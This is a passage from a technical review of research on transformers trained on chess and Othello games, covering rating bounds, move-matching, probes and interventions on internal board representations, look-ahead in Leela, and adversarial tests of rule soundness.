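One could treat a crowd of human players as a single oracle with the average skill of its members, but the crowd's most popular move can be much better than a move drawn from it at random. The bound applies to a model that reproduces the crowd's probabilities, and Zhang and colleagues' models did better by not reproducing them.

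Junkin and Nathanson's move-list model did not come near the bound, so in practice its strength was limited by how well it learned. They trained another language model on board positions, rated it at 2630, and put the move-list model about 500 points lower. That gives the move-list model a rating of roughly 2130, far below full-strength Stockfish.

### Predicting moves or predicting values

A game record gives the move a player chose but usually nothing about how good the alternatives were. Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024), in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, tested how much this matters. They took positions from 10 million Lichess games, had Stockfish evaluate them, and trained the same kind of transformer to predict three different things:

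- **Best move (behaviour cloning).** The network predicts Stockfish's preferred move, and the policy plays the legal move with the highest probability.
- **Position value.** The network estimates the chance of winning from a position. A program tries every legal move and plays the one that leaves the opponent worst off.
- **Action value.** The network estimates the chance of winning after a particular move, and the policy plays the move with the highest estimate.

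None of these three methods is quite the same as training on game records, because the networks received the board as a FEN string and the cloning network imitated Stockfish instead of the people who had played the games. But cloning is the closest of the three to next-move prediction, and it produced the weakest network. The table gives ratings relative to the cloning network.

| Prediction target | Puzzles solved | Agreement with Stockfish's best move | Rating, same number of games | Rating, same number of examples |
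|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best move | 65.7% | 56.7% | 0 | 0 |
| Position value | 77.5% | 58.5% | +257 | +264 |
| Action value | 83.3% | 63.0% | +492 | +252 |

A position with thirty legal moves provides thirty action values but only one best move. The same million games therefore provided about 1.6 billion training examples for the action-value network, but only about 55 million each for the position-value and cloning networks. When Ruoss and colleagues gave all three networks 40 million examples, the action-value network lost its advantage over the position-value network, but the cloning network was still about 250 points behind.

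They attribute this gap to the labels, which identify the best move but don't show whether the second-best move is nearly as good or loses at once. They suspect that training on Stockfish's full distribution over moves would close most of the gap, but they didn't test this. Computation may matter too, because the value-based policies run the network once for every legal move, while the cloning policy runs it only once. Human game records show a spread of moves in common openings, but the frequencies reflect popularity as well as quality.

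Ruoss and colleagues removed duplicate positions from their data, so a common opening position counted only once. When they instead sampled positions as often as they occur in real games, the share of puzzles their action-value network solved fell from 83.3% to 49.9%. A model trained on complete game records gets positions at those natural frequencies, so much of its training is on the same few openings.

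The comparison also shows that a higher legal-move rate doesn't always mean stronger play. When Ruoss and colleagues let the networks choose from every encodable move, the cloning network chose a legal move at least 99.5% of the time, while the action-value network, the stronger player, did so at most 10.5% of the time. Stockfish doesn't assign values to illegal moves, so training didn't teach the action-value network to score them low. In actual play, the network chooses only from legal moves.

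Their largest action-value network, with 270 million parameters, reached a blitz rating of 2895 against humans on Lichess, which is grandmaster level. Against other programs it reached only 2299, while the version of Stockfish that labelled its training data reached 2713. Junkin and Nathanson's bound would predict that a network trained by a consistent teacher falls short of that teacher.

One network's two ratings differ by about 600 points, so ratings from different pools should be compared with caution. Ruoss and colleagues suggest that the gap may arise because humans resign lost positions where programs play on, because programs punish tactical mistakes more severely, and because the two pools may not be calibrated to each other. Zhang and colleagues also rated their models through games between programs, but their caps came from human players' ratings. If programs are harder opponents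 at that level too, the ratings understate the models' strength.

### Matching a player's moves

Some researchers want a model that predicts what a person will play, including the mistakes. They usually measure this by move-matching accuracy, the share of positions in which the model's first choice is the move the human made. *Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) reports an accuracy of 57.1% for a model called Maia-3, compared with a previous best of 55.9%. The test used 884,049 positions from Lichess blitz games, excluding the first ten moves and positions where a player was short of time.

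Maia-3 takes the board directly as input, along with both players' ratings. Adding the seven previous positions raised its accuracy substantially. Monroe and colleagues point out that players form plans and reveal weaknesses, so earlier moves help to predict later ones. In theory, this improvement is expected if a player's past moves are evidence about who is playing.

An accuracy of 57.1% may sound low, but even a perfect predictor would fall well short of 100% because people don't all play the same move. Suppose that in some position, 60% of players at a given level make a tempting capture, 25% find the best move and 15% play something else. Three models that know these figures exactly could use them in different ways:

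- A model that always plays the most common move captures every time and matches 60% of the players.
- A model that always plays the best move matches 25%.
- A model that samples moves at the human frequencies matches 0.60² + 0.25² + 0.15², or about 45%.

A model that samples moves in proportion to how often people play them plays most like those people over many games, but always choosing the most common move gets the highest matching score. The same low-temperature rule let Zhang and colleagues' models outplay the players they were trained on. So a model tuned to match moves can become stronger than the people whose moves it predicts. In positions where the most common move is a mistaken capture, though, the rule makes the model play it every time.

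In practice, too, a stronger network can match human moves less often than a weaker one. In *UniMaia*, Siu and Istead (2026) tested a network from Leela Chess Zero, a top engine that learns by playing against itself. Its first choice matched human blitz moves 41.3% of the time, while the original Maia models, which imitate amateur players, matched 50.4%. They then left the Leela network unchanged and added a second network that reads a written prompt and adjusts the first one's move probabilities. After training on human games, the combined system, UniMaia, matched 55.5%.

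A UniMaia prompt can specify ratings or an opening, and the move probabilities shift gradually as the specified rating rises. When the prompt specifies a rating far below those in the training games, UniMaia partly reverts to stronger moves, probably because the underlying network is still a strong engine. Siu and Istead tested UniMaia only on recorded positions, so its playing strength at each specified rating is unknown.

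Monroe and colleagues trained the same architecture on human games, producing Maia-3, and separately on games Leela played against itself. The second model reached a rating of 2374 when it always played its most probable move.

Frisoni and colleagues tried to imitate individual grandmasters. They trained ten copies of Karvonen's model, each on one grandmaster's games, and computed the loss only on that player's moves. The copies matched their players' moves only slightly more often than the original model did. For Magnus Carlsen, the original model matched 47.2% of his moves in unseen games, the models of the other nine grandmasters averaged 48.1%, and his own model matched 49.3%. So about 0.9 of the 2.1 percentage points gained came from learning to predict grandmasters in general.

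Their playing strength improved more. Against Stockfish's weakest level, counting a draw as half a point, the original model scored 54.1%, while the ten copies scored between 57.8% and 65.6%. The players in these games had an average rating of 2817 and would have beaten that opponent easily. Some of the shortfall came from illegal moves. When Frisoni and colleagues blocked them for the five best copies, the average score rose from 64.1% to 77.1%.

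They then combined those five copies into one network, called Mixture of Masters, with a component that selects two of them at each layer as the game proceeds. It scored 15 points more than the original model. It also beat control versions built the same way from models trained on random subsets of the same grandmasters' games, so keeping the players separate seems to have helped.

Frisoni and colleagues argue that models trained on everyone's games drift towards average play and lose rare but effective ideas. A majority vote discards moves that few players choose, both blunders and brilliant sacrifices. A system that can identify which player to follow in a given position could keep some of those sacrifices, much like the model that learns from different specialists in open and closed positions.

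Predicting a strong player's moves more accurately doesn't always make a model play better. *CHSM8* includes versions of its model adapted to 14 individual players. The version for Hikaru Nakamura improved the most at predicting its player's moves, but it also lost the most strength, falling from 1890 to 1850. The other 13 stayed about as strong or became very slightly stronger.

### What a rating can establish

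These results show that the models do not play by recall alone. After about move 15, a game against a new opponent rarely matches one in the training data. Ruoss and colleagues' largest network solved 95.4% of its test puzzles, though only 1.33% of the starting positions had appeared in training. Recall could still account for much of the models' opening play.

Surface statistics are harder to rule out as an explanation for a model's play. It is difficult to see how a model could rely on them to make forty legal moves against an unfamiliar opponent. But a rating doesn't measure which squares a model keeps track of, and a model can earn a respectable rating while losing one game in five to an illegal move.

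Models that track the board can reach the same rating while choosing moves in different ways, because a rating depends only on wins, draws and losses. For example, three models could all be rated 1500. The first was trained on games by players rated 1000 and plays the move most of them would play. The second infers from the moves so far that it is continuing a 1500-rated player's game, and plays as that player would. The third compares the positions its possible moves lead to, but often misjudges them. The first model would avoid mistakes that only a few of those 1000-rated players make, but would fall into any trap that catches most of them. The third might avoid that trap but blunder elsewhere.

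A higher rating wouldn't show whether a model had learned to play or only to imitate the text. Ruoss and colleagues designed their action-value policy to choose moves by their predicted results. Their cloning network has no such built-in step, and its lower rating doesn't show whether it learned to do something similar internally.

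## What probes and interventions find inside the network

A network's activations might show whether it tracks the board, which its ratings can't. As a transformer processes a game, each layer produces a list of numbers, called activations, for every token, and the next layer takes them as input. If the network uses the board position to help choose a move, the activations must contain some trace of that position.

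### How a probe works

Researchers usually look for that trace with a probe, which they train as follows:

1. Freeze the trained network, run it on recorded games, and save the activations after a chosen layer at each move.
2. Replay the same games with an ordinary rules program, and label every square with what stands on it.
3. Train a small classifier to predict those labels from the activations, leaving the network itself unchanged.
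4. Test the classifier on games that it did not see in training.

The simplest probe is linear. It computes softmax(Wx), where x is an activation vector, W is a table of learned weights, and softmax turns the scores Wx into probabilities. These scores are only weighted sums of the activations. A non-linear probe has an extra layer and can do some computing of its own, so it is harder to tell how much of its success is due to the network.

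Even a linear probe can get many squares right without relying on anything the network learned. Some squares are usually empty, and a network with random weights still passes on some information about the moves it receives. The standard control is therefore to probe an untrained copy of the network. Both effects help the probe on this copy too, so any higher score on the trained network reflects something that training added.

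Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, argues that a raw probe score has no fixed meaning and should be compared with two reference points. The floor is what some simple part of the input already predicts, and the ceiling is what the whole input could predict. The useful figure is the share of the gap that the probe recovers:

(probe − floor) / (ceiling − floor).

The maximum accuracy for a probe that predicts a chess or Othello board is 100%, because the moves determine the position. The maximum is lower and unknown for a probe that predicts a player's strength, since a rating can't be determined exactly from forty moves.

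A high probe score doesn't prove that the network uses the information. Researchers can test this with an intervention, in which they change the activations so that the probe decodes a different board. If the network uses the information, its moves should fit the new board.

### Othello-GPT

Li and colleagues applied both methods to Othello. In this game, a player places a disc to trap a line of the opponent's discs between the new disc and another of the player's own. The trapped discs change colour. A move can therefore recolour discs placed much earlier in the game, but the record lists only the square where the new disc went.

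Othello-GPT has eight layers and a vocabulary of 60 tokens, one for each square where a player can place a disc. The input doesn't indicate which squares are neighbours. One version trained on 20 million games of random legal moves and another on about 140,000 championship games. The first version's top choice was illegal 0.01% of the time and the second's 5.17%, compared with 93.29% for an untrained network.

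A non-linear probe on the random-games version misread only 1.7% of squares at its best layer, compared with 26.2% on the same layer of a network with random weights. The championship version's error was 9.4% at its best layer. Reading information out of a network isn't enough to show that the network uses it, because the probe on the random network got nearly three-quarters of the squares right even though that network almost never picked a legal move.

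To intervene, Li and colleagues picked a square and adjusted the activations in small steps until the probe's output for that square changed to a disc of the other colour. They repeated the edit at every layer from the middle of the network onwards. The reason, according to *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn* (2025), is that several layers build the internal board and several use it, so one layer may be enough to read the board, but controlling it may require editing more.

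The researchers then compared the network's top moves with the legal moves on the altered board, counting an error for each illegal move included and each legal move missed. The network averaged 2.68 errors per position without the edit and 0.12 with it. In a second set of 1,000 cases, where the altered board was one that no legal game could reach, the average fell from 2.59 to 0.06. No training game contained such a board, so the network can't have been repeating what players did in that position.

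This is strong evidence that the network tracks the board, but it reveals little about whether the network can choose good moves, because the training games were random and the ideal policy for this version is to give every legal move the same probability. Li and colleagues edited one square at a time and measured how much the probability of the network's chosen move changed. In the random-games version, the squares that mattered were mostly those that made the move legal. In the championship version, many other squares mattered too, which hints that it had learned something about how experts choose moves.

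### "Mine" and "yours"

Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found that a linear probe could read the board with 99.6% accuracy when the labels were "mine", "yours" and "empty", from the point of view of the player to move. A linear probe trained to report black, white or empty reached only 75%. Li and colleagues had concluded that the network represents the board non-linearly because their linear probes had errors above 20%, but Nanda and colleagues traced that failure to the labels.

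The two sets of labels describe the same board, but the player to move changes every turn, so a black disc is "mine" on one move and "yours" on the next. If the network uses the relative labels, a linear probe for "black" would have to reverse its weights every turn, which it can't do because its table of weights W is fixed. A probe may therefore fail only because the researcher chose the wrong labels, even though the network contains the information.

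The linear code also made interventions simpler. To change a square, Nanda and colleagues added a vector to the activations at each layer,

x′ = x + αv,

where v is the probe's direction for, say, "mine" on that square and α sets the strength. Changing a disc's colour this way left an average of 0.10 errors, and erasing a disc left 0.02. The same kind of edit can work across different rules. *MetaOthello* (2026) describes networks trained on several variants of the game, in which a probe from the classic version could alter the board in another variant about as well as that variant's own probe.

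The internal board doesn't account for everything the network does. Nanda and colleagues compared the layer where a probe first read the whole board correctly with the layer where the network's provisional moves first became correct. From about the middle of the game, the moves were sometimes correct at an earlier layer than the board, and this happened more often as the game went on. Late in the game, few squares are empty and most of them are legal moves, so the network may be able to find a legal move by a shortcut. Editing the board in these late positions still cut the errors from 1.99 to 0.11, so the network was also using the board.

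The network also becomes less reliable late in the game. Nanda and colleagues' probes lost accuracy there, and *From States to Dynamics* (Cao, Hindupur and Ba, 2026) found that the total probability on illegal moves rises during the game and reaches 7.1% at move 58. This is much higher than the 0.01% error rate because it counts probability on illegal moves even when the top choice is legal. That probability matters if the model samples its moves instead of always playing the most probable one.

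Cao and colleagues also looked for signs of rule-breaking in the activations. Linear probes could distinguish legal from illegal moves and tell apart three kinds of illegal move: those onto occupied squares, those that trap nothing and those that only the opponent could have made. A cruder signal, based only on how far the activations shift from one move to the next, ranked an illegal move above a legal one about 68% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. They did not settle whether the network uses any of this information.

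### A board built from many small rules

Nanda and colleagues point out that Othello-GPT can't compute a position by replaying the moves one at a time, as a programmer would, because doing so would require as many layers as the game has moves.

A 2024 analysis found that the network relies on many local rules. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (Singh, Wen and colleagues, 2025) summarises and extends that analysis. One neuron in an early layer follows a rule like this: if a disc has just been played on A4, and B4 and C4 are occupied, mark B4, C4 and D4 as the opponent's. The rule covers only those squares, so the same pattern elsewhere on the board needs a separate rule. It can also be wrong. If the disc on B4 already belonged to the player who moved, nothing in that row changes colour, and C4 might still belong to the other side. Something else in the network then has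 to correct the mistake. Neurons in later layers respond to patterns that make a particular move legal.

Singh and colleagues automated the search for such neurons. For each neuron, they trained a decision tree, a short series of yes-or-no questions about the board, to predict the neuron's activity. Trees with at most four questions in a row described 913 of the 2,048 neurons in layer 5 well. Replacing those neurons with their trees still let the network predict legal moves accurately, but removing the neurons sharply reduced its performance.

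They also tested individual rules. Suppose a move to H3 is legal because of a line of discs along a diagonal. Switching off the neurons for that diagonal should make the network much less likely to play H3, but should matter less when H3 is legal because of a different line. For the 48 squares outside the central block, the move's probability fell below a tenth of its original value in 34.4% of cases when the neurons matched the line that made the move legal, and in 7.9% when they didn't. So the neurons do roughly what their trees describe, but in about two-thirds of the matching cases other parts of the network kept the probability from falling that far. Singh and colleagues note that some of the remaining computation doesn't follow local rules, including circuits that carry changes of ownership from one move to the next.

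Although these rules are local, many of them update the position, which a model relying on surface statistics wouldn't track. The interventions show that the board these rules produce affects the network's moves. This way of tracking the board is untidy and probably fails most often in unusual positions, where a rule may be missing or several may fail together.

The results above all come from one small network. Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, trained seven kinds of language model on Othello, from GPT-2 to 7-billion-parameter versions of Mistral, LLaMA-2 and Qwen2.5. When trained on the full set of random games, every model produced an illegal move less than 0.1% of the time. Earlier training on ordinary text often made a model worse at Othello.

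Yuan and Søgaard also questioned the reliance on probes, which can pick up spurious correlations. They instead looked for a linear transformation to align one model's activations with another's on the same games. The aligned activations had similarity scores between 69% and 97%, which they consider stronger evidence of a shared board representation than earlier work provided.

That conclusion goes too far. The models in this comparison were trained on only 20,000 games. After that much training on random games, they still chose an illegal move between 24% and 38% of the time, so what they had in common was not an accurate representation of the board. It could have been something simpler, such as which squares are occupied or how far the game has gone. The fully trained models' error rates of under 0.1% are better evidence that other architectures can learn the rules. It is puzzling, though,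 that the error rate rose to between 2.8% and 6.2% when these models had to produce two moves in a row, far more than two independent errors at the lower rate would explain.

### A chess network trained on human games

The Othello results were much weaker for networks trained on human games, which might mean that a network needs millions of random games to form a good internal representation of the board. In *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, Karvonen (2024) suspected instead that the set of human games was too small, and turned to chess, where much more data is available.

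Karvonen trained two networks on 16 million Lichess games, one with 8 layers and 25 million parameters and the other with 16 layers and 50 million. The networks processed the moves one character at a time, and the text contained no ratings. The smaller network made legal moves 99.6% of the time and the larger one 99.8%. Against the weakest level of Stockfish 16, rated roughly 1300, they scored 46% and 64%, counting draws as half a point. Karvonen also checked a random sample of 100 games for memorisation, and by the tenth turn none of them matched a game in the training data.

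For each layer and square, Karvonen trained a linear probe to classify the square as empty or as holding one of the six kinds of piece from either side, 13 options in all. The best probes on the larger network correctly classified 99.6% of squares in new games, compared with 74.7% for probes on a network with random weights. If the random network's score is used as Garg's floor, the trained network closes about 98% of the gap between that floor and perfect accuracy.

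An accuracy of 99.6% per square still leaves about one wrong square in every four positions. Some of those errors may come from the probe, but one misplaced piece can make an illegal move look legal. The internal board also forms surprisingly late. It was most accurate at layer 6 of the smaller network. The larger network didn't reach comparable accuracy until layer 12, even though one might expect a deeper network to work out the board early and leave more layers for choosing a move.

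To test whether the networks use this board, Karvonen found the piece that the network was about to move in each of 5,000 positions. Karvonen then subtracted that piece's probe vector from the activations, without changing the text, and sampled five new moves. The table shows how many of the larger network's moves were legal on the real board and on a board without the piece.

| | Legal on the real board | Legal with the piece removed |
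|---|---|---|
| Activations unchanged | 99.9% | 40.5% |
| Piece erased internally | 85.4% | 92.0% |

The unedited network scores only 40.5% in the second column because it usually still moves the missing piece. Erasing the piece inside the network raises the score to 92.0%.

At least 6.6% of the edited network's moves (92.0 minus 85.4) were legal only if the piece was gone. Some of them put another piece on the square it had occupied. This suggests that the edit removes the piece from an internal board, because an edit that merely discouraged moves by that piece would leave the remaining moves legal on the real board too.

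The edits also had side effects. When Karvonen erased a pawn, for example, the network's representation of the other pawns became less distinct. These results may not apply to every network, since *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model* (2026) found that the board state recovered by probes had little causal connection to the predicted moves in the models it tested.

### The skill vector

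Human games also contain information about the players. Karvonen trained a probe to predict White's rating from the network's activations between turns 25 and 35. Its average error was 150 points, compared with 215 on a random network. This isn't very informative, because most of the players were rated between 1550 and 1900 and even a poor guess would be fairly close. A second probe was trained to separate players below 1550 from players above 2050. It was right 90.5% of the time on the larger network and 69.3% on the random one.

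To test whether this estimate affects play, Karvonen averaged the network's activations separately over 2,000 games by strong players and 2,000 by weak players, then subtracted the weak-player average from the strong-player average to get a skill vector. Adding this vector to the activations should make the network continue as if the players were stronger, and subtracting it should do the opposite.

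Karvonen tried this in games against Stockfish's weakest level, some from the normal starting position and others after 20 random moves. Each figure below is the network's score over 5,000 games.

| Network and starting position | Unchanged | Vector added | Vector subtracted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Larger, normal start | 69.6% | 72.3% | 11.9% |
| Smaller, normal start | 49.6% | 54.8% | 5.5% |
| Larger, after 20 random moves | 16.7% | 43.2% | 5.9% |
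| Smaller, after 20 random moves | 15.7% | 31.3% | 3.6% |

Subtracting the vector made the network play worse, as many kinds of damage would, although more than 98% of its moves were still legal. The gain from adding the vector is more surprising, because random damage is very unlikely to improve play. In games with random openings, adding it multiplied the larger network's score by 2.6 without any change to the weights or the game text. The network could therefore make better moves than the ones it had been making.

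Karvonen's explanation is that the network plays worse when it infers that the player is weak. Random moves include blunders that good players rarely make, so an ideal predictor would predict more weak moves after them, as in the example of Strong and Weak. Consistent with this, Karvonen's probe classified 99.4% of 4,000 games with random openings as low-skill. The vector would then work by overriding that estimate. This would also explain why the vector adds so little from the normal starting position. The training games have an average rating of 1690, above the network's own strength, so a network that is already predicting moves for players at that level has little to gain from a higher skill estimate.

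If this is right, the network tracks the board and adapts to a particular player, and its score after a random opening understates how well it can play. It would also mean that a network can infer a player's strength from moves alone, whereas ChessGPT's base model hardly responds to ratings stated in the text.

The vector may contain more than skill. By turn 30, games between strong players probably differ from games between weak ones in other ways, such as the number of pieces left and the arrangement of the pawns, and the subtraction would capture those differences too. After a random opening, adding the vector might help mainly by making the activations more like those of an ordinary game.

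The vector might also concentrate probability on fewer moves, as a lower temperature would, since Zhang and colleagues found that stronger players' moves vary less. This seems less likely, because the same effect should have helped from the normal starting position, where the larger network gained less than three points.

The probe's 99.4% result on the random openings is weaker evidence than it appears. The probe was trained on ordinary games and can only output "strong" or "weak", so it might label any sufficiently strange game "weak".

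The random opening lowered the larger network's result by about 53 points, and the vector restored only half of them. Unless the vector corrects poorly for inferred weakness, something else must also contribute to the loss. Some of the remaining loss may come from the positions themselves, which are unlike anything in the training data and may be harder to track or judge.

A direct test would compare the network's moves in the same position when it was reached by clumsy play and by competent play. If the network plays worse after clumsy play because it infers that the player is weak, adding the skill vector should remove most of the difference.

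### Looking ahead

Adapting to a player's strength is still a form of imitation. Choosing moves for their consequences would go beyond imitation, and the clearest evidence of a network doing this comes from Leela Chess Zero, which is not a language model. Leela receives the board directly instead of reconstructing it from text. Researchers studied its policy network, which outputs move probabilities, without the search program that normally accompanies it.

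*Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) describes a puzzle in which White sacrifices a knight on g6, a pawn captures it, and a rook gives checkmate on h4. If the network has worked out the checkmate, information about h4 should affect its choice of the first move. The network could instead play the knight move because it resembles other good sacrifices.

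Researchers used activation patching to test which squares held information the network needed. They made a small change to a position, such as adding or removing a piece, that changed the best move. They ran the network on both versions, then copied the activations for one square from the changed version into the original. If this made the network much less likely to play the right move, that square held information the network needed.

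On average, patching the destination of the third move (h4 in the example) had an effect large enough to cut a move's probability from 50% to 13%. The largest effect among the 61 squares with no special role was less than a third as big, measured in log odds.

Jenner and colleagues also found a component that often carries information from the third move's destination to the first move's. Cutting that one connection, out of about 1.5 million, noticeably reduced the probability of the right move in more than a tenth of the puzzles. A probe predicted the third move's destination with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% for a probe on a network with random weights.

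These results come from a favourable selection of positions. Jenner and colleagues kept only puzzles that Leela solved and a weaker network did not, and examined a single line of play. In *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, Cruz (2025) extended the work and found that Leela can process information about positions up to seven moves ahead and considers more than one line. How much it looks ahead depends heavily on the position.

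The version of Leela that Jenner and colleagues studied learned partly by imitation, through supervised training on the output of an earlier Leela that searched through possible moves. So look-ahead can develop in a network that learns its moves by matching another player's choices, though this network also learned to predict the results of games, which may have helped. Its training data also recorded how the earlier Leela divided its search among the possible moves, while a human game record contains only the move played. A network trained on text also has to work out the board position from the moves before it can look ahead. In Karvonen's larger network, only four layers remained once the representation of the board was accurate, which may not leave much room for look-ahead.

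Even in Leela, look-ahead doesn't always determine the move. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) extracted the move Leela would have played if its computation had stopped at each layer. In thousands of puzzles, an intermediate layer had the right move but the final output did not. Jenner and colleagues' tests gave similar results on these puzzles, so the look-ahead was still working. The later layers had replaced the solution, often a sacrifice, with a quieter move.

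Sandmann and colleagues suspected that a learned preference for safe play caused these failures. When they altered the activations to give less weight to the opponent's threats, the network solved 71.7% of the puzzles it had lost in this way. They also found that the training objective would have rewarded the right moves had such positions come up in training, because the search that supplies Leela's training targets put an average of 93.1% of its weight on those moves. Leela seems to have applied a preference that works in ordinary games to positions where it fails. The preference also helps in some puzzles. With the same change to the activations, on a general set of 10,000, Leela solved 519 more but failed 129 that it had been getting right.

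## Tests built to make the model fail

The argument that these networks keep an internal board relies heavily on how rarely they break the rules. Karvonen's larger chess network made legal moves 99.8% of the time. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) uses a simple game to explain why such a figure can mislead. In cumulative Connect-4, two players take turns dropping disks into seven columns until the grid is full, and a move is illegal only if its column is already full. If the columns are 1,000 disks high, a model that ignores the game and gives every column a probability of one in seven still proposes a legal move in more than 99% of positions, because few positions contain a full column.

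Legal moves are much harder to guess in chess. Walker and Lyons (2026), in *CHESS-WORLD-MODEL*, wrote each move as a starting square and a finishing square, and found 1,968 different moves in 10 million games. A typical position allows about thirty of them, so picking at random would produce a legal move about 1.5% of the time. A network that makes legal moves 99.8% of the time has therefore learned a lot about the board, but that rate doesn't show whether the remaining errors are scattered slips or come from a gap in its knowledge that ordinary games rarely expose.

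### Two routes to the same position

Vafa and colleagues built their tests on the Myhill-Nerode theorem, a result about formal languages. It implies that for any two different states of a game, some sequence of moves, possibly a long one, is legal from one and illegal from the other. For example, one pair of Connect-4 boards allows the same next moves. The shortest sequence that distinguishes them has four moves, and about 8.8 × 10²⁷ sequences of 29 moves don't distinguish them. A test that checks only the next move would not detect that a model confuses the two boards.

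The compression test starts with two move orders that reach the same position. Vafa and colleagues sample 30 continuations from the model after the first move order, then check whether the model also accepts them after the second. The model accepts a continuation if it gives every step at least a 1% probability, and it fails the test if it rejects even one.

The distinction test takes two different positions and considers the move sequences that separate them, meaning those that are legal from one position but not the other. Recall is the share of these sequences that the model also treats as separating the positions. Precision is the share of the sequences the model treats as separating them that actually do.

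Vafa and colleagues ran both tests on the two Othello networks that Li and colleagues had trained. They also added detours, replacing some of a network's moves with random legal ones, and counted the games in which the network still made no illegal moves.

| Measure | Trained on championship games | Trained on random games |
|---|---|---|
| Compression | 0% | 98% |
| Distinction, precision | 65% | 99% |
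| Distinction, recall | 27% | 100% |
| Legal games, no detours | 100% | 100% |
| Legal games, 1% of moves replaced | 66% | 99% |
| Legal games, 10% of moves replaced | 5% | 97% |

The detour results are more worrying. An Othello game has about 60 moves, so with a 1% chance of a detour at each move, only about 45% of games contain one. The championship network failed in 34% of games, so roughly three-quarters of the games with a detour ended in an illegal move. Without detours it never failed, even though its top choice on recorded games is illegal about 5% of the time. This is probably because its own top choices lead to positions it handles well.

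The compression score of 0% is harder to interpret. As with Strong and Weak, even an ideal predictor of human games would give a move different probabilities after different routes to the same position. A legal but poor move might get 1.2% after one route and 0.8% after the other, which puts it on both sides of the test's 1% threshold. This is almost certain to happen at least once over 30 long continuations, so even a predictor that tracked the board perfectly would fail. Random games avoid the problem because every legal move is equally likely and well above 1%. The test is therefore a fair measure of board tracking for the network trained on random games, but for the championship network it doesn't distinguish illegal moves from unpopular ones.

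In the same paper's best-known example, Vafa and colleagues turned New York taxi trips through Manhattan into lists of directions, such as "East, North", and trained transformers to predict the next direction. For new pairs of start and destination, 97% of the routes from a model trained on shortest routes were the shortest possible, and a probe could identify the model's current intersection 91% of the time. But the model's compression score was only 10%. With random detours at 1% of turns, 69% of its routes were valid, and with detours at 10% of turns, only 8% were.

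Another model, trained on random walks through the city, handled detours far better. Even when detours replaced half its turns, 97% of its routes were valid. It still failed the compression test at half of the locations, although it would have scored 100% if the test had checked only one turn ahead. When Vafa and colleagues drew the street map implied by its routes, they found streets running in impossible directions and flyovers that don't exist. So a model with an incoherent map can still produce valid routes after most detours, at least on the kind of trip it was trained on.

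### An opponent that looks for illegal replies

András Balogh and Márk Jelasity, in *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model*, wanted a test that didn't depend on a probability threshold. They ask only whether a model is sound. Let s be any legal sequence of moves, W(s) the set of moves that are legal next, and m(s) the move that the model chooses. The model is sound if

m(s) ∈ W(s) for every legal s with W(s) not empty.

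Soundness doesn't require a model to produce every legal move, which would be completeness. Earlier theory had established that no learner can be guaranteed to achieve both from examples alone, even for quite simple languages, while soundness by itself is possible under reasonable assumptions. A single counterexample disproves soundness, so the task is to find one efficiently. Their strongest adversary plays White against the model and only ever makes legal moves:

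1. It lists its own legal moves.
2. For each one, it reads off the probabilities that the model would give to Black's replies.
3. It notes the highest probability on any illegal reply.
4. It plays the move for which that number is largest.

The model answers with its most probable move. If that move is illegal, or if the model declares the game over too early, the adversary wins. Otherwise the game continues.

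Balogh and Jelasity trained 24 transformers with 86 million parameters each, using six sets of games and four training objectives. Three sets contained random legal games. The others contained 500,000 high-quality games, 8 million games in which Stockfish played White against engines of varying strength, and the 16 million Lichess games that Karvonen had used. The first objective was ordinary next-token prediction. The second trained the model to spread its probability evenly over all legal options, which teaches the rules more directly but teaches nothing about which moves are good. The other two combined each of these objectives with a board probe trained together with the network.

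The table covers the two objectives without a probe. Each failure rate comes from 1,000 games that began with ten moves from a training game. This variant of the adversary adds up the probabilities of all illegal replies instead of taking the largest.

| Training games | Legal moves on unseen games, next-token | Failed against random moves, next-token | Failed against adversary, next-token | Failed against random moves, all-legal-moves | Failed against adversary, all-legal-moves |
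|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500,000 random | 96.3% | 95.4% | 100% | 97.5% | 100% |
| 2 million random | 99.1% | 85.4% | 99.9% | 93.1% | 99.9% |
| 10 million random | 99.9% | 67.3% | 99.4% | 87.4% | 96.7% |
| 500,000 high-quality | 96.4% | 82.3% | 100% | 99.4% | 100% |
| 8 million Stockfish | 99.8% | 14.9% | 64.4% | 91.3% | 98.5% |
| 16 million Lichess | 99.9% | 10.7% | 48.1% | 91.4% | 95.1% |

None of the 24 models is sound. Two models with the same 99.9% legal-move rate failed against random moves in 67.3% and 10.7% of games, so large differences don't show up in that rate. More training games helped with both objectives. Another 24 models, which used the LLaMA architecture instead, were even less sound.

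Some of these failures are more serious than others. The models trained to give all legal moves equal probability score very badly in the table, but they usually lasted a long time before failing. Against random moves, the Lichess version lasted an average of 132 moves after the opening, counting each player's moves separately. Balogh and Jelasity had removed all training games longer than 150 moves, and many models became extremely unreliable once a game passed that length. They take this as a sign that the models don't use an abstract board, since the rules are the same on move 151 as on move 150. The inference is reasonable, but a weakness that begins after 75 moves by each side would rarely matter in practice.

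False endings also need careful interpretation, because their meaning depends on the training data. The original adversary got the next-token model trained on 10 million random games to make an illegal move in about 45% of games and declare a false ending in about 50%. None of those training games ended by resignation, so the false endings are errors. But 70% of the Lichess games stop before the rules require it, usually because a player resigned after a blunder. A Lichess-trained model that predicts the end of the record in a lost position may be imitating a player who resigns. That prediction violates the definition of soundness, but it isn't evidence that the model has misread the board.

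The most common illegal moves included moving a piece that was blocked or had to stay put because of a check, and more complicated violations such as jumping over pieces or castling when it wasn't allowed. The strongest adversary produced relatively more of these. They could mean that the model had tracked the board incorrectly, but they could also mean that it had tracked the board correctly and misjudged which moves were legal. Moving a piece that isn't there, or one of the opponent's, would clearly point to a tracking error.

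### Why the human games held up

In the table, the next-token models trained on large sets of sensible games did best. This seems to contradict Vafa and colleagues, whose networks learned more from random sequences than from purposeful ones.

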